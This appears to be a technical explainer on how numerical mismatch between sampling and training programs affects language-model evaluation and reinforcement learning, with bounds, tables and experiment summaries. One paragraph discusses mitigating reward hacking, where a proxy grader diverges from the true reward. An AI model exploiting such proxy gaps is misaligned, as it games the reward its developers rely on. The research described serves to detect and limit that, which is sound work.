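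Some developers care about the average reward over the worst responses, known as conditional value-at-risk. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) notes that averaging over the worst share α of outcomes can magnify an error by up to 1/α. Combined with the TV inequality, this limits the change in conditional value-at-risk to (b − a) × TV/α. If program A scores 100 on every answer and program B scores 0 on 1 percent of answers and 100 on the rest, the overall average falls by 1 point from A to B, but the average over the worst 1 percent falls by 100 points.

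### When the grader also has numerical errors

The grader is often a neural network too (a reward model), and its implementation can differ between the two programs in the same ways as the language model's. The change in expected reward is then at most the sum of two bounds. Switching from program A to program B with the grader fixed changes the expected reward by at most (b − a) × TV. Switching the grader's implementation with program B fixed changes it by at most the average absolute difference between the two graders' scores on program B's responses.

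If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total variation distance is 0.05 and the average grading difference is 0.02, the expected reward changes by at most 0.07. Ni and Lai similarly separate errors in the reward from errors in the model of the environment.

A threshold can magnify the grader's error. If the grader passes every response that scores at least 0.5 and rounding moves scores by up to 0.02, the mark can change for any response within 0.02 of the threshold. If 8 percent of responses are that close, the grader's contribution to the bound is 0.08 instead of 0.02. For a language model that grades with a single word, "pass" or "fail", the grading difference is the TV distance between its distributions over that word before and after rounding. If the grader reasons for 1,000 tokens before its verdict, the bound comes from the TV distance for the whole text and is as loose as the bound for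 the answer.

Graders can also differ from the intended reward by much more than rounding. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) treats the score as a proxy with a known correlation ρ to the true reward under a base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. By the variance inequality, a new policy can change the average of this part by at most σ√(1 − ρ²) × √χ². *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same coefficient to penalize policies that move away from the base policy. With σ = 0.5, ρ = 0.9 and χ² = 0.01, the unexplained part can shift by at most 0.022, so a larger rise in the proxy must include some improvement in the true reward.

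## When reinforcement learning samples and trains with different numerics

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights so that highly rewarded responses become more likely. Training needs a huge number of responses, so most systems generate them with a fast serving engine such as vLLM and compute the weight updates with a separate program. The two programs run the same weights through different implementations, but the update treats them as one policy. This mismatch distorts the update, and the next update starts from the resulting weights.

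Call the serving engine the sampler, with probabilities q, and the training program the trainer, with probabilities p. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the trainer's expected reward fastest. The gradient of p(y) equals p(y) times the gradient of log p(y), so

policy gradient = average over responses y from p of r(y) × (gradient of log p(y)).

The score is the gradient of log p(y). Training methods usually replace the reward r(y) with an advantage, which here means the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of other responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise, and it doesn't change the average update because scores average to zero under p.

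The formula averages over responses sampled from p, but the system samples them from q. Multiplying each response's term by the importance ratio w(y) = p(y)/q(y) restores the correct average. Ignoring the mismatch amounts to setting every ratio to 1.

In the earlier two-token example, suppose program A (0.6 and 0.4) is the trainer, program B (0.55 and 0.45) is the sampler, and the first token earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. The score of the first token with respect to its own logit is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the true gradient for that logit is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Without the ratio, the system computes 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. If it also subtracts a baseline of 0.6 from the rewards, it computes 0.25. The same mismatch can therefore make the update too small or too large.

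### A bound on the bias

For one token in a fixed context, the true and the computed gradient add up the same products of score and advantage, weighted by p in one case and by q in the other. Their difference is

bias = sum over tokens v of (q(v) − p(v)) × (score of v) × (advantage of v).

If no advantage exceeds A_max in size and no score is longer than G, then, as Wu and Xu prove,

‖bias‖ ≤ 2 × A_max × G × (mean TV).

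In the example without a baseline, A_max is 1, G is √2 and TV is 0.05, so the bound on the length of the bias is 0.141. The actual length is 0.028.

Normalized or clipped advantages satisfy the assumption about A_max. Wu and Xu also assume that the sampler can produce every token that the trainer can. The bound doesn't need this assumption, but the correction does, because a ratio can't account for tokens that the sampler never draws.

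A finite G is harder to justify. At temperature 1, the score with respect to the logits has norm at most √2. But training changes the weights, and the score with respect to the weights also depends on how steeply each logit responds to them. If a logit equals a × b × x, where a and b are weights and x is an activation, its slope in a is b × x, which is unbounded. For fixed weights and a maximum context length, some finite G exists because there are finitely many contexts, but there are too many to search, and G changes after every update. The largest gradient seen so far is therefore an estimate of G, not a guaranteed bound.

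The theorem also assumes that both programs receive the same contexts, but in training the sampler generates the earlier tokens too. For a response of n tokens, the score is a sum of n token scores, so its length is at most nG. The bias is then at most 2 × A_max × nG × TV, where TV is now measured between the distributions over whole responses. For 1,000 tokens, at the average KL measured for BF16, this bound is 1,260 × A_max × G. The gradient's length is at most 1,000 × A_max × G, so the bound allows a bias larger than any possible gradient. For FP16 the bound is about 150 × A_max × G.

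### The measured bias and the effect of clipping

Wu and Xu measured the bias for the logits only, on the first token of their 500 prompts. They assigned an artificial advantage of +1 to the most likely token, +0.5 to the next four and −0.5 to the rest, and then centred these values. The table gives the bias as a share of the gradient's length. The trainer is always the FP32 reference.

| Sampler | Tokens with a ratio more than 0.05 from 1 | More than 0.20 from 1 | Bias without correction | Bias with ratios clipped to 0.9–1.1 | Bias with ratios clipped to 0.8–1.2 |
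|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FP16 | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| vLLM, BF16, batches of 50 | 11.5% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| Transformers, BF16 | 12.8% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| FP8 weights | 34.7% | 10.7% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| BF16, eager attention | 46.9% | 20.5% | 28.2% | 23.2% | 18.6% |

The bound was 9 to 11 times the measured bias for every sampler, partly because the tokens that the sampler draws most often have the shortest scores. The score of a token with probability p has length at most √2(1 − p).

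Exact ratios would remove the bias, but their product over a long response can vary greatly, which makes the updates noisy. Clipping limits each ratio to between 1 − c and 1 + c. It fully corrects every token whose ratio lies in that range and leaves an error of |p − q| − cq for each other token. In the two-token example without a baseline, the first token's ratio is 1.09. Clipping with c = 0.1 restores the true gradient of 0.24, and c = 0.05 gives 0.231. Common variants are truncated importance sampling, which caps only large ratios, and masked importance sampling, which discards terms whose ratio is too large.

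PPO, a widely used training method, has its own clipping rule to limit how far one batch of responses can move the policy. It stops raising a token's probability once the ratio of new to old probability passes about 1.2, and stops lowering it once the ratio falls below about 0.8. If the old probability comes from the sampler, numerical error can move the ratio away from 1 before the weights have changed. With FP8 weights, a tenth of the tokens start outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

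PPO's clipping rule also doesn't limit some of the worst errors. Suppose an expert-routing change gives a token a probability of 0.001 in the sampler and 0.9 in the trainer. The ratio is 900, and if the advantage is negative, PPO applies the full 900-fold weight. In Li and colleagues' *Trust Region Masking* experiments, adding PPO clipping to token-level importance sampling made training less stable.

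### Rare tokens

Numerical error can move an unlikely token's ratio further from 1 than a likely token's, as it did for the earlier pair with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, write ε_max for the largest absolute logit error. To first order, the log-probability of a token with probability p changes by

(1 − p) × (its own logit error) − (sum over the other tokens of probability × logit error).

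The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so each part is at most ε_max(1 − p), and the log-probability error is at most about 2ε_max(1 − p). At BF16's average ε_max of 0.257, the bound is about 0.005 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.51 for one with probability 0.001.

The formula can fail for errors of ordinary size. Suppose a token has probability 0.99, its logit falls by 0.25 and the only other token's logit rises by 0.25. Its log-probability falls by 0.0065, but the formula gives a bound of 0.005. The proof uses probabilities at a point between the two sets of logits, where p may be lower. The exact worst case is ln(1 + (1 − p)(exp(2ε_max) − 1)), which gives 0.0065 here.

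The bound doesn't single out extremely rare tokens, since 1 − p is already 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1. Li and colleagues therefore add a selection effect. The sampler is more likely to draw a token when rounding has raised its logit, so the rare tokens it draws tend to have higher probability in the sampler than in the trainer. If the logit errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the most probable gap in log-probability for such a token is between σ² and 2σ². With σ = 0.045, the typical BF16 change, this range is 0.002 to 0.004.

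These gaps accumulate because they are always in the same direction, but they are small. Normal errors of this size can't explain sudden collapses. Larger errors on particular tokens could, and Wu and Xu found some among the 10,000 tokens they drew from each sampler. The ratios ranged from 0.72 to 1.29 for vLLM in BF16 with batches of 50, from 0.29 to 5.0 for FP8 weights, and from a billionth to 125 for eager attention.

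*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* addresses this by making both programs drop every token whose probability is less than about 2 millionths of the top token's. This changes the expected reward by at most the largest reward times n(1 − Z), where Z is the smallest share of probability the programs keep in any context. With n at the 16,384-token limit in the paper's experiments and a largest reward of 1, the bound is informative only if the dropped share stays below 0.00006 in every context. Li and colleagues report that almost no probability is lost in nearly all contexts, which does not show that this condition holds.

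When Qwen3-14B-Base was trained on competition maths problems, the KL divergence between sampler and trainer grew rapidly without a correction and stayed stable with pruning. With pruning and masked importance sampling together, the peak score on AIME 2025, a maths competition, was about 27 percent higher than without a correction.

### Bounds on the training objective

Many training methods maximize a surrogate objective, a stand-in for the expected reward that they can estimate from responses the sampler has already written. The surrogate averages the reward times the sum over tokens of (w − 1), which approximates the change in expected reward from the sampler's policy to the trainer's. The approximation is inexact because it uses the contexts that the sampler reached, while the trainer's policy would reach others.

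*Trust Region Masking* (Li et al.) bounds the error of this prediction by using the performance difference lemma to write the error as a sum over tokens. Each term is at most a constant times the product of the next-token TV and the TV between the two programs' contexts. The table assumes 4,096 tokens, rewards between 0 and 1, and a KL of at most δ = 0.0001 in every context. K is the KL between whole responses.

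| How the bound limits the distance between contexts | Formula | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the TVs of the earlier tokens | n(n − 1)δ | 1,677 |
| Apply Pinsker's inequality to the KL of the earlier tokens | (4/3) n^1.5 δ | 35 |
| Apply Pinsker's inequality to the whole response, with K = 0.01 | 2n√(δK) | 8.2 |

If the developer also knows that TV is at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 per response, the last limit falls to 4.1. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar bounds and finds that a form based on average divergence is tighter for long responses.

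Li and colleagues call a bound of 1,677 vacuous because the largest possible reward is 1, and describe their own guarantees as non-vacuous. By the same standard, 35, 8.2 and 4.1 are also vacuous, since the two expected rewards can't differ by more than 1. Applying Pinsker's inequality directly to the KL divergence already limits their difference to √(4,096 × 0.0001/2), or about 0.45. With K = 0.01, the limit is 0.07.

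The surrogate can predict a change greater than 1, and its error can then exceed 1 as well, so the comparison isn't exact. But the theorem guarantees a higher reward only when the predicted gain exceeds the bound. Each token adds at most its average TV to the prediction, so with K = 0.01 the predicted gain is at most √(nK/2), or about 4.5, and no policy can satisfy the condition with the 8.2 limit. When the ratios are close to 1, the terms w − 1 largely cancel over a response, and the predicted gain is at most about √(K/2) = 0.07, which is also far below 4.1.

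The error is the difference between the real change and the predicted one, so in that case it is at most about 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.14. The second formula in the table is informative for responses of up to about 380 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, it is informative only if the KL is below about 0.000003 in every context, which is a quarter of the average that Wu and Xu measured for FP16.

If the KL stays below the threshold in every context the sampler can reach, the paper's rule for discarding mismatched responses discards nothing. Otherwise, the bound no longer applies. Li and colleagues therefore use the share of accepted responses to test this assumption, and recommend keeping it above 70 percent. They also prove a version of the bound that doesn't need the assumption but subtracts the share of discarded responses from the guaranteed gain. At 70 percent acceptance, this lowers the guarantee by at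 least 0.3 on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

The rule helped when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems with vLLM as the sampler. Training stayed stable with a threshold of either 0.05 for the largest KL or 0.001 for the average. But the theorem can't explain this stability, because for a largest KL of 0.05 and 4,096 tokens, the second formula gives a limit of about 2,600 with each TV capped at 1.

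### How a small bias builds up

A bias of 3 percent looks harmless for one update. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain how it can grow. They split the average update at each token into two parts:

average update = (average reward) × (average score) + (covariance of reward and score),

with every average taken under the sampler. The covariance carries the information about which tokens earn rewards. They call the other part drift. It is zero when the programs agree, because scores then average to zero.

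In the two-token example without a baseline, the average score for the first logit is 0.55 − 0.6 = −0.05. The drift is 0.55 × (−0.05) = −0.0275 and the covariance is 0.2475, which sum to 0.22. If every response earned a reward of 1, the true gradient would be zero and the update would be entirely drift, which pulls the trainer towards the sampler. The sampler then receives the new weights and rounds them again, so the target moves and the error can compound. Training on text from a fixed model is stable, even if that model is quite different, because the target doesn't move.

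Marek and Ryabinin tested this by adding a fixed random offset to the sampler's weights while training Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, a number puzzle. Larger offsets led to earlier collapse. Truncated importance sampling was stable at the smallest offset but collapsed at about step 180 at the middle one and step 40 at the largest. Their own correction, score centering, removes the drift by subtracting the average score, and it was stable at all three offsets. In the example, score centering gives 0.2475, slightly above the true 0.24, because the covariance still uses the sampler's probabilities. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) adds a KL penalty that keeps the trainer near the sampler.

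They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, on maths with three levels of quantization in the sampler:

- **FP8:** Training without any correction was stable for 800 steps and reached 58 percent accuracy on the training problems.
- **FP8 with stored keys and values in FP4:** The uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52 percent and truncated importance sampling 51 percent.
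- **INT8 with stored keys and values in INT4:** Score centering reached 30 percent, truncated importance sampling 12 percent, and every other method less than 5 percent.

### Changing the format or matching every bit

Qi and colleagues reduced the mismatch by running both the sampling and training programs in FP16. They collected 1,460 maths problems, each of which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time, so a sound training method should approach 100 percent accuracy on them. They ran the test in two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat.

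| Method | Format | Peak training accuracy, VeRL | Peak training accuracy, Oat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a common training method, without correction | BF16 | 73% | 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with truncated importance sampling per token | BF16 | 82% | 88% | Collapsed |

Masked importance sampling over whole responses was the only correction for GRPO that stayed stable in BF16, scoring 95 percent on the training problems and 34 percent on AIME 2024. A plain policy gradient with importance ratios in FP16 scored 99 and 39 percent. The differences between training methods almost disappeared in FP16, which suggests that they came mainly from how well each method corrected for the mismatch.

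Training in BF16 with an FP32 sampler was also stable, but sampling took nearly three times as long. FP16 outperformed BF16 on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and OctoThinker-3B. OctoThinker-3B became unstable in BF16 after about 150 steps.

FP16 reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a sampler whose log-probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. It shares the trainer's model code and fixes the order of every sum, so comparing it with vLLM isolates the effect of numerical differences.

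On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with one update per batch of responses, the vLLM run began to degrade after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. On Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, VeXact kept a training reward of about 0.93. With vLLM, the reward eventually fell almost to zero when the trainer recomputed the old probabilities in PPO's ratio, and to about 0.4 when the sampler supplied them.

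When the trainer recomputed the probabilities, the usual KL monitor stayed close to normal for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. The monitor compares the updated policy with the trainer's own earlier probabilities, so it can't detect a difference between the trainer and the sampler.

### Remove the mismatch, correct for it or tolerate it

The case for removing the mismatch rests on these paired runs, and FP16 has little downside where a model's values fit its range. Bitwise agreement is harder to achieve. Marek and Ryabinin call removing the mismatch completely impractical, because kernels whose results don't depend on batch shape take a lot of engineering and use GPUs less efficiently. Matching the arithmetic also doesn't fix a separate mismatch in large systems, which generate responses while the trainer is still updating, so the sampler often runs weights that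 are several updates old.

In the VeXact experiments, a run that corrected for the mismatch by truncating the ratio at each token and rejecting responses with a large total mismatch closely tracked the bitwise-identical run. But the experiments used VeXact itself as the reference for judging the corrections, and a developer without such a reference has to choose the thresholds by trial and error.

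Corrections also leave what Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap, because weights optimized for the trainer may not be the best ones for the server. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward inequality limits the resulting loss in expected reward to the sum of two TVs between trainer and server. One is measured at the weights that are optimal for the trainer and the other at the weights that are optimal for the server. At 1,000 tokens, the limit is about 0.15 for FP16's average KL if both sets of weights have the same mismatch, but it is vacuous for BF16.

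The measured loss may be much smaller. Qi and colleagues ran one fixed model in BF16, FP16 and FP32, and it scored 29.9, 30.9 and 28.4 percent on AIME 2024. The 5-point advantage of FP16 training over masked BF16 training therefore probably comes more from better learning than from a gap at deployment.

Wu and Xu take the third position with their contracts, which tolerate differences below a stated limit. Their BF16 samplers with fused attention met the contract's limit on mean KL, yet BF16 runs collapsed in the experiments of Qi and colleagues, so a limit on mean KL can't guarantee that a training run won't collapse. The contract's separate limit on importance ratios does better, because BF16 fails it on low-margin prompts and the contract then allows the developer to turn on a correction. Wu and Xu didn't test the contract on a full training run.

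The main disagreement is over whether a mild mismatch is safe. Marek and Ryabinin's uncorrected run with an FP8 sampler was stable for 800 steps, while in the VeXact experiments, vLLM runs of the same 30-billion-parameter model degraded after 280. Response length may explain much of the difference. The VeXact runs allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens, while Marek and Ryabinin describe their sequences as short. The two teams also normalized rewards differently. Marek and Ryabinin expect mild mismatch to destabilize training eventually, after more steps than they could run.
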